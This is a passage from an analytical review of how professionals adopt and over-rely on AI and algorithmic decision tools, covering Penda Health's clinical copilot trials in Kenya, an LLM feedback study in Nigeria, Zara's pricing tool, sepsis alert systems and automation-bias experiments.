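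The truth is probably less bleak. The researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases and found that many were matters of judgement. In most, the tool had not flagged a problem, such as a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing could count as having followed harmful advice, although the mistake was her own. Schemmer and colleagues want to exclude this kind of coincidence from measures of reliance.

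Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have included some. The two groups of reviewers therefore probably applied different standards, unless the tool's advice got worse between the two reviews.

### Green, yellow and red

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background of every visit. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows one of three signals:

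- Green: a tick, meaning no concerns.
- Yellow: a bell, meaning a moderate concern. The clinician can open it or ignore it.
- Red: a pop-up about a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can keep the original decision.

This design took a lot of testing. Penda first considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. An early version had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Another raised red alerts when the notes lacked details of the patient's history that Penda's clinicians didn't normally record, and Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue.

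A case reported in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* shows the advantage of automatic alerts over a button that clinicians must press for advice. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, so she would have had no reason to ask for a second opinion. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

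### The "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response was red for at least one part of the record. Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a viral cold and gets a red alert. The visit stays red if she acknowledges the alert but keeps the antibiotic. If she removes it, the software rechecks the notes and will probably return green or yellow. Shadow mode made it possible to calculate the same rate for clinicians who never saw an alert.

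At the start, the rate of unresolved red alerts was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, but the rate alone doesn't explain why clinicians left so many unresolved. In one case, the software raised several red alerts about an infant with low oxygen, who later died. Red alerts weren't reliably visible at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

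Penda's staff then watched clinicians in every clinic and found that the software had become slow because so many people were using it at once. Engineers rebuilt it to respond in under three seconds on average. They also stopped it from recommending tests the clinics didn't offer.

In March, Penda began what it calls active deployment:

- A respected colleague in each clinic, known as a peer champion, showed others how to use the tool and coached them every week.
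- Training sessions discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care.
- Each clinician received their own left in red rate and learned which tenth of their colleagues they fell into. Many were surprised by how they compared.
- Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had already collected the medicine.
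- Managers publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

The "left in red" rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Among clinicians with the tool, the rate at the best tenth percentile fell from 20% to zero, but the highest rates rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that the clinicians with the highest rates had generally lost interest.

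### Fewer errors, but for several possible reasons

To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with the tool than without it, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Induction period (February) | Main period (March and April) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
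| Tests ordered | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that, in the main period, physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

Korom and colleagues take the larger effects in the main period as evidence that active deployment works. It may well have helped, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of other changes. By March, the software was faster, the alerts were more reliable and better suited to the clinics, and clinicians had had a month of practice. Because Penda chose at random who got the tool, the comparison within each period is randomised. But everyone who had the tool entered the coaching period at the same time, so the comparison between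 periods is an ordinary before-and-after comparison.

The confidence intervals also overlap. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, a gap as large as the one between 4.3% and 12.7% would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the tool's true effect on treatment had not changed. The estimate for tests moved slightly in the opposite direction. Penda could have measured the effect of coaching by coaching only a random half of the clinicians who had the tool.

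OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. In OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the company adds that it also advised on the tool's development. It therefore had a clear interest in a good result, although hiding the groups from the raters limits how far this could have affected their ratings. (The study's headline total of 39,849 visits also seems to contain a slip. Its own group counts add up to 39,579.)

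The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Clinicians had to see about 14 patients with the tool to avoid one treatment error, so avoiding each error took very roughly 48 extra minutes of a clinician's time. That could be worthwhile for patients, but a busy clinic would need more staff to cover the longer visits.

### A randomised trial without added incentives

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the background version helped patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

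Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. The trial was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect for a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

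The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it doesn't test the full package that Penda used in March. It also doesn't show how untrained staff would respond. It began four days after the earlier rollout ended, and some clinicians in both groups had probably already used the tool and received coaching. If they learned from that experience, it would reduce the difference between the groups.

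Reviewers of the notes were more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan appropriate (1.71) when the clinician had the tool. But the two groups did not clearly differ in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, which could mean that the tool had become quicker to use or that clinicians were spending less time on its alerts.

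### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The raw figures show slightly more failures with the tool, while the adjusted figure suggests fewer. Both can be correct if the two groups saw patients at different clinics. Here is an invented example with two clinics, one of which treats sicker patients.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 18 of 600 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
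| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients in the tool group were at the clinic that had sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis shows the benefit because it compares patients within the same clinic.

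The real groups were just as uneven. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the clinicians varied in where they worked and how many patients they saw.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide. Agweyu and colleagues also estimated the effect for each clinic, and 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it sounds, because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another. NPR reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

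### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the tool's recommendations safe and appropriate, or mostly so, 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest neutral. They also judged whether each clinician's response was justified.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
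| Followed fully | 195 (19.5%) | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 (57.3%) | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 (23.2%) | 18 | 214 |
| All | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) | 716 (71.6%) |

The 71.6% is a share of all responses, not only overrides, and about two thirds of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed part of the advice. The panel disapproved of 92% of the 232 outright rejections. The pharmacists in Leuven, by contrast, saw no need to act on 97% of the overrides they reviewed.

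The panel may have been too strict, because it worked from written records and could not consider good reasons that the clinician had left out. In Penda's earlier survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. If a busy clinician forgot to write that note, a reviewer would probably think the override was unjustified. Partial adherence could also mean following the useful part of a recommendation and sensibly leaving the rest.

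In the same data, counting partial adherence as acceptance, clinicians rejected 22% of the recommendations that the panel considered safe or mostly safe (206 of 918) and 40% of those it considered unsafe (17 of 42). This suggests that they could tell good alerts from bad slightly better than chance, although the panel considered few alerts unsafe, which makes the 40% figure less certain.

The left in red rate counts every uncleared alert as a failure, including those the clinician was right to reject. Suppose a clinician sees 400 patients and gets one red alert in each of 160 visits. If 4.2% of those alerts are unsafe, she would have to follow about seven unsafe recommendations to reach a rate of zero. A target somewhat above zero would be safer, and so would letting clinicians mark an alert as wrong so that it no longer counts against them.

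### Writing for the tool

The software uses only what clinicians type, so they can clear a red alert by changing either the patient's care or just the notes. If an alert asks about chest pain, a clinician can ask the patient or simply write "no chest pain". Penda ranked its staff on their "left in red" rates, which gave them a reason to change just the notes. There is no direct evidence that anyone invented findings, but several results are also consistent with clinicians having learned to write notes that avoid red alerts.

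Notes were longer with the tool, at about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490 without it. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where fuller notes could reduce errors without any other change in care. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues see this as learning, which would be the opposite of the skill loss some researchers fear, but clinicians could also have been learning to write notes to suit the software.

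The researchers also had language models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this difference could reflect Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. After weeks of trying to meet one language model's criteria, clinicians may have written notes that another model would rate more favorably.

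The colours were somewhat related to quality, however. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended red for treatment, 54% of those that ended yellow and 34% of those that ended green. They also found fewer wrong prescriptions with the tool, and those errors are harder to fix by changing the wording alone. In the later trial, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, so clinicians seem to have changed at least some of what they prescribed.

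But the physicians who rated the visits never met the patients. Like the software, they relied on notes, so the study can't fully distinguish improvements in care from improvements in note-taking.

### Checking the patients in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was the revised one. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

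Three academic physicians rated the plans for 59 of the patients using only the written records. The researchers had picked these patients because the on-site physician had found serious problems in the first plan or a large difference between the two versions.

| Who judged the plans | Plans with an error before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, 59 patients | 63% | −15.8 points |
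| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | 93% | −3.6 points |
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% | −0.9 points |

Only the first change is statistically clear. The physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement in most respects, though they found slightly fewer missing medications and care instructions. In the laboratory testing, the health workers dropped 30 malaria tests after the feedback that would have been negative. But they added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. The feedback did not make them significantly better at matching treatments to the conditions that the tests found.

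The health workers were very positive about the feedback, reporting that it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and contained an error in 0.5%. A pilot evaluated by their opinions, or by a review of their notes, would have looked like a success.

The health workers were also poor at choosing which advice to take. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have done so and 34% of those that would have moved the plan further away, so by this measure their choices were barely better than chance.

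This doesn't prove that the gains in Kenya were only on paper. The Nigerian health workers had no peer champions or coaching, and they knew that their plans would not affect the patient's treatment. The on-site physicians could also have been wrong. Much of their disagreement with the academics seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics saw more benefit in the extra care that the model recommended for these patients, and they may have been right about the long-term risk.

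Still, the Kenyan trial also found clearly better notes but no clear benefit to patients. The reductions in errors from the 2025 study are probably upper estimates of how much care improved. Penda could check this by having a second clinician examine a small random sample of patients, which would cost far less than a trial with 139,000 people.

The Penda results also come from an old model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that its models had already improved rapidly since the version Penda used, and they have improved much further since then. A current model should give fewer harmful recommendations and might win more trust. It could also give more useful alerts, since Njeri told NPR that she found the advice helpful only about half the time, though seldom wrong. But accuracy was not the main obstacle at Penda, where clinicians fully followed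 fewer than two in ten red alerts even though the panel approved of more than nine in ten.

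## Staff involvement, peer influence and incentives

Penda Health introduced its peer champions, coaching and rankings together, so its results can't show which of them mattered. Other organisations have tried similar measures separately, but mostly without choosing at random who received them.

### Clearance prices at Zara

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, holds clearance sales of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country decides every week which prices to cut. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes a tool that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. In a controlled pilot in Belgium and Ireland in 2008, the tool raised clearance revenue by almost 6%.

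Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that many Zara managers did not voluntarily adopt a tool that recommended sale prices. Zara had expected them to, because their pay rose with the revenue they generated. In the winter 2010 sales, managers followed the recommended price in 61.0% of cases in the 34 countries where Zara owns the stores, and in 46.4% of cases in the 22 franchise countries. When managers departed from a recommendation, they usually set a lower price, often cutting a price that the tool had advised them to keep.

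They seem to have kept using an old rule of thumb, cutting the price of anything that would not sell out before the sales ended. Suppose a shop has 300 dresses and six weeks left, and sells 20 a week at €20. At that rate the stock would last 15 weeks, so a shop following the rule would cut the price. If a cut to €12 raises sales to 30 a week, the shop sells 180 dresses instead of 120 but takes in €2,160 instead of €2,400.

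The data fit this explanation. For each extra week the stock would last, managers were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation. The old rule also encouraged managers to merge price groups so that they had fewer prices to set. In countries where Zara owned its stores, managers were 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation for each additional price group. Franchise managers, however, followed the tool slightly more often when they had more prices to set.

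Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not measure whether each departure gained or lost revenue. Some managers may have known about a local holiday or a change in fashion, but such private information wouldn't obviously make them cut prices more often just because stock was high.

### Two changes to Zara's screen

The tool's screen originally copied the layout of the old reports, which emphasized stock and speed of sales. In summer 2011, Zara added a revenue score, which was clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at regular prices. This had no detectable effect on adherence. In summer 2012, Zara added the same manager's score for the same products and week a year earlier. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in own-store countries.

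Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the second change worked because a score means little without something to compare it with. That is plausible, but Zara made both changes for everyone at once, so the 9.5-point estimate comes from comparing two groups that already differed. Own-store managers worked at headquarters, had to use the tool (though they could override it), and had helped to improve its screen. The true effect is larger than 9.5 points if the changes they had asked for also raised their own adherence, and smaller if franchise managers were catching up anyway.

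The quarter of franchise managers who had followed the tool least raised their adherence by 15.3 points, while the quarter who had followed it most lowered theirs by 4.7. The researchers interpret this as a larger effect on the managers who needed it most. Some of the difference is probably regression to the mean, since people selected for an unusually low or high figure tend to be closer to average when measured again.

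By winter 2013, revenue scores had improved overall and average adherence was still below 70%. Because nobody sorted the recommendations into good and bad ones, the study can't show whether managers had become more selective or only more compliant.

### Drivers who follow other drivers

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026, first published online in 2023), in *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, studied the launch of an algorithm that recommends where drivers on a large Asian platform should wait for passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it clashed with their own experience of that place at that time, or when other drivers were doing something else. They copied one another most when they were uncertain. Drivers who had more experience, or for whom the algorithm had worked well, copied other drivers less and followed the algorithm more.

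These are field data from a launch, which makes copying hard to identify. If several drivers ignore a recommendation and head for a stadium, they may be following one another, or they may all know that a match is about to end.

Drivers may also have good reason to ignore the algorithm, because it is designed to make the whole system efficient. Suppose a driver expects to earn $12 by staying put and $10 by moving to a district that is short of cars. Moving would bring the platform an extra $5 but cost her $2. In a survey reported in *i-Rebalance* (2024), 99 drivers for the Chinese platform Didi were more likely to accept recommendations that promised a higher income or matched their own preferences. They were answering questions about hypothetical trips, though, with no fares at stake.

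### Choosing the first users of a pilot

If people copy their colleagues, it matters how the first users are spread across teams. If an organisation had ten teams of six, and people kept using a tool only when at least half of their teammates used it, giving the tool to one person in each team would soon leave no users, because each would see five colleagues working without it. If all six members of one team got the tool, they would all keep using it. Real people don't follow such a neat rule, but the ridesharing results suggest that first users are more likely to keep using a tool if they are grouped together than if they are scattered.

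Copying also complicates the evaluation. If users and non-users share an office, non-users may pick up habits from the tool, which would shrink the difference between the groups. An organisation can avoid this by randomising whole teams, though it then needs enough teams for a fair comparison.

Starting a pilot with the best performers may be risky, even though colleagues look up to them. In the randomised experiment on Taobao, Ni and colleagues found that agents with low customer ratings gained most from access to the assistant. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. When these agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from the chat and replied more slowly, so it may have disrupted a routine that already worked. If star performers drop a tool because it disrupts their work, colleagues whom it would have helped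 may do the same.

A mixed team seems better, with some members who stand to gain and at least one whose opinion the others respect. That person should be willing to say openly when the tool is wrong, because colleagues can copy uncritical acceptance as easily as rejection.

### Who helped to build Sepsis Watch

Hospitals have involved staff most thoroughly in sepsis warning systems, and the three best-documented systems date from 2018 to 2022. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, earlier warnings had worn out the staff without helping patients. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital built a replacement, Sepsis Watch, for its emergency department.

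Emergency doctors, ward and intensive care doctors, nurses, statisticians and IT managers designed the alert system together over two years. They decided to send alerts to the hospital's rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients, instead of to the busy emergency doctors. A nurse checks the record of each flagged patient and phones the doctor, who decides whether to treat. The nurses met the designers repeatedly and tried out successive versions of the screen.

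Before the launch in November 2018, the hospital ran the tool in shadow mode for three months and set the threshold so that one nurse could handle the alerts. Clinicians who had helped with the design promoted it to colleagues as a home-grown tool, and the team never used the words "artificial intelligence" when presenting it. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four people working full-time for a year.

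Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months later. The nurses were enthusiastic, but the doctors were less so. Doctors preferred a call from a person to a pop-up, which they tended to ignore, but one complained that "every single call we get is completely disruptive to workflow". Another could predict that a call would come an hour after they ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The tool used such orders as an input, so doctors sometimes got calls about what they already suspected.

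The nurses found ways to make the calls more welcome, such as discussing several patients at once and avoiding shift changes. Some also waited for more information before phoning, which used up some of the warning time. After the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring calls about patients whom doctors had already treated or cleared.

Only three of the eight nurses had taken part in the design, so participation alone is unlikely to explain the group's enthusiasm. The nurses had also received thorough training in person and regular figures on the programme's success, while doctors heard about it by email and in meetings. The doctors were also the ones whose work the calls interrupted. Staff involvement may have helped mainly by producing a better tool and routine, which would also benefit colleagues who had no say in the design.

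### Response rates and deaths

Johns Hopkins developed a sepsis alert system called TREWS and tested it in five hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians' feedback led the developers to delay each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ failure. The University of California San Diego introduced its sepsis prediction model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the hospital surveyed nurses about their needs, revised the alert with them, and had physicians review the model's output in shadow mode.

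| | Response to alerts | Reported fall in deaths | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | No rate reported | None reported | – |
| TREWS | 89% evaluated, of which 38% confirmed as sepsis | 3.3 percentage points | Patients whose alerts had no prompt response |
| COMPOSER | 94% acknowledged, about 55% passed to a physician | 1.9 percentage points | A forecast based on the period before launch |

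Sendak and colleagues published only figures from before Sepsis Watch launched, when 62% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within three hours. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, mistakenly cites this figure as an improvement due to Sepsis Watch. The review also describes a newer test of the model on about 205,000 visits at another hospital group, but that test measured accuracy, not how staff respond.

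The 89% for TREWS measures how often clinicians dealt with the alerts, not how often they agreed with them. They confirmed sepsis in only about a third of all alerts. The mortality figure reported in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* compares patients whose clinicians acted within three hours with patients whose alerts went unaddressed. Staff may respond faster on quiet shifts, or to patients who are easier to treat, so the alert may not account for the whole difference.

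Nurses using COMPOSER each received fewer than two alerts a month, which probably helps explain why they ignored so few. They passed along 55 of every 100 alerts, but in earlier tests about 20 of every 100 were correct. If that rate held in practice, at least 35 of the 55 were false. Boussina and colleagues did not examine what happened to patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

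The death rate among sepsis patients was 10.3% before COMPOSER and 9.5% after, a fall of 0.8 percentage points. The reported fall of 1.9 points instead compares 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER, given the season and the patients' condition. The adjustment is reasonable, since the five months after the launch included winter. But more than half of the estimated benefit depends on it, and the fall was statistically clear at only one of the two hospitals.

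Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, argues that working with clinicians from the start was probably a major reason for TREWS's success. He contrasts TREWS with a widely used model from the software company Epic. Staff at one large hospital system acknowledged only 13% of that model's alerts. Mirugwe admits that the two systems differ in many other ways. One obvious difference is accuracy, since an independent test found that only 12% of the Epic model's alerts were correct.

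Some randomised evidence suggests that sepsis alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alerts, compared with about 60% without them. The trial did not test the effect of involving staff in the design of the alerts. A hospital group could test this by inviting clinicians at a random half of its sites to set the threshold and the routine, and giving the other half a standard version.

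### Paying people to agree

An organisation could skip all this work and simply reward staff for following the tool. The earlier calculation about blame shows what would happen. (*F* is the blame for following wrong advice, *O* the blame for overriding right advice, and *R* the cost to a professional's reputation of following at all.) If she also earns a bonus *B* each time she follows, overriding is better for her only when the probability *p* that the advice is right satisfies

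*p* < (*F* + *R* − *B*) / (*F* + *O*)

With the earlier numbers (10 for *F* and *O*, 4 for *R*), a bonus of 4 cancels the damage to her reputation and lowers the threshold from 70% to 50%, which improves her yes-or-no decisions if both kinds of error are equally serious. A bonus of 10 lowers it to 20%, so she can gain by following advice she thinks is probably wrong. The organisation can't easily find the right amount, because it doesn't know what its staff fear or how much.

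An adherence target has the same defect. Ana and Ben, from the first section, each overrode 30 of 100 recommendations, Ana always correctly and Ben at random. If their manager requires them to follow 80% of recommendations, each must make ten fewer overrides. Ben's correct decisions rise from about 58 to 62, but Ana's fall from 100 to 90. On Taobao, setting the same usage target for everyone would have pushed the best agents towards a tool that made their service worse.

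Paying workers to follow good advice makes more sense when they lose something by following it. In the ridesharing example, the platform could offer the driver $3 to move, and both would be better off.

### Rewarding outcomes or justified decisions

Suppose the professional instead earns a bonus *G* for every correct final decision, whether or not she followed the tool. Overriding is then better for her when

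*p* < (*F* + *R* + *G*) / (*F* + *O* + 2*G*)

With the same numbers and a *G* of 20, the threshold falls from 70% to about 57%. A larger bonus brings it closer to 50% but never below, so overpaying does not lead her to follow bad advice.

An outcome bonus gives people a reason to decide well, but it may not be enough, because they also need to see which of their decisions worked. At Zara, managers' pay already depended on revenue, yet they kept cutting prices to clear stock, perhaps because they believed this would raise revenue.

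Outcomes are also a noisy measure of one person's work. If two employees each decide 100 cases, and one is typically right 80% of the time and the other 75%, the weaker one will get more right about one time in five. Rewarding whole teams over a longer period reduces the effect of luck. The organisation has to adjust for case difficulty, or staff will avoid the hard cases.

Targets can also differ by type of case. After Kesavan and Kushwaha's trial, for example, the car-parts retailer could question overrides for established parts and leave those for new parts alone. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by overriding selectively when past data were scarce. Their overrides could do harm when the managers were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

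When outcomes are unclear or take a long time to appear, an organisation can ask experts to judge whether decisions were justified, as the Kenyan panel did. The experts should assess each case before they see the tool's advice or the outcome, because either could sway them. They also need to review decisions that followed the tool, because if they check only overrides, staff can avoid scrutiny by accepting every recommendation.

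Suppose a team followed 900 recommendations and overrode 100, and experts review 30 of each. They judge 27 of the decisions to follow justified (90%) and 18 of the overrides (60%). Overrides made up half of the sample but only a tenth of the decisions, so the two rates should be weighted by their share of all decisions. This gives a score of 87%, compared with 75% if the 60 reviews were simply pooled. The team can raise its score by making fewer poor overrides or by catching more of the tool's mistakes, but not by accepting advice that the experts would have rejected.

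## Overreliance and how to limit it

Coaching, peer champions and bonuses are meant to get staff to follow a tool's recommendations more often. When these measures work, staff may also start accepting the tool's mistakes.

### Three reasons for accepting wrong advice

Automation bias means favouring a machine's output over better evidence. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. It is not the only reason people accept wrong advice. Suppose a tool reports that a scan is clear when it shows a tumour, and the radiologist agrees:

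- Reasonable deference: she studies the scan, sees nothing suspicious, and accepts the answer because the tool has a better record than she does.
- Reduced effort: she only glances at the scan because the tool has already checked it, and misses a shadow she would normally have seen.
- Automation bias: she sees the shadow and thinks it looks like a tumour, but decides that the tool must be right.

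The log looks the same whether a professional relied too much on the tool or had good reason to defer to it. Deference can be the right policy even when it leads to a wrong answer, as long as the tool is right more often than the professional and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

### Why checking declines as a tool improves

Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Staff check 80% of its answers, and a check catches nine errors in ten, so 28 errors get through. The developers then improve the tool so that it gets only 40 wrong. Staff notice and check only 20% of its answers, so about 33 errors get through, more than before. Staff would have to check at least a third of the answers to keep the number at 28 or below.

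Staff understandably check less now that they find about one error in every 28 checks, down from about one in 11. If each check takes five minutes, finding one error takes more than two hours. That is too long to spend on finding a misfiled form, though it is probably justified when the error could be a missed cancer.

Ni and colleagues cite research by Dell'Acqua that found workers often put in less effort as AI tools improved. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean there was no cancer. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

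### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In an experiment also included in Sánchez's review, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This sequence resembles a successful launch followed by a run of errors.

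| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table compares results with right and wrong suggestions, not with unaided reading, so part of each gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave. The system was also wrong far more often than real systems are, and no patient depended on the answers.

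People may defer to human advice as readily as to AI advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. Warning people that machines make mistakes would address only part of this problem.

Training in how AI fails doesn't reliably prevent overreliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. According to Sánchez, these physicians reasoned less accurately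 than the others. The trial had 44 participants. It had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

### Doctors and a mistaken patient classification

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, *PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026) tested whether doctors would notice that an AI's classification was wrong if the results contradicted it. Doctors recruited online treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

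The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

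| | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients but only three of the others. At the stated recovery rates, that difference would mean about five fewer recoveries.

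Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that this could be reasonable deference. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. Each doctor also saw limited evidence. A typical doctor in the first experiment gave the drug to about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With groups that small, the two recovery rates would differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance. A doctor who initially trusted the labels had no strong reason to stop.

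The doctors' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse, but trust in AI explains only part of it. For "low sensitivity" patients, the average doctor could compare about 11 who got the drug with 19 who didn't, and about 70% of each group recovered. The AI had also labelled these patients as unlikely to benefit much. Yet the doctors rated the drug at 47, apparently because they saw many patients recover after taking it. Psychologists call this a causal illusion, and it can occur without any AI. An earlier study by the same team found similar results among members of the public, using a classification that wasn't explicitly attributed to an AI. The experiments with doctors didn't include a group given labels from a human or a group given no labels, so it's unclear how much of the error came from the AI's authority.

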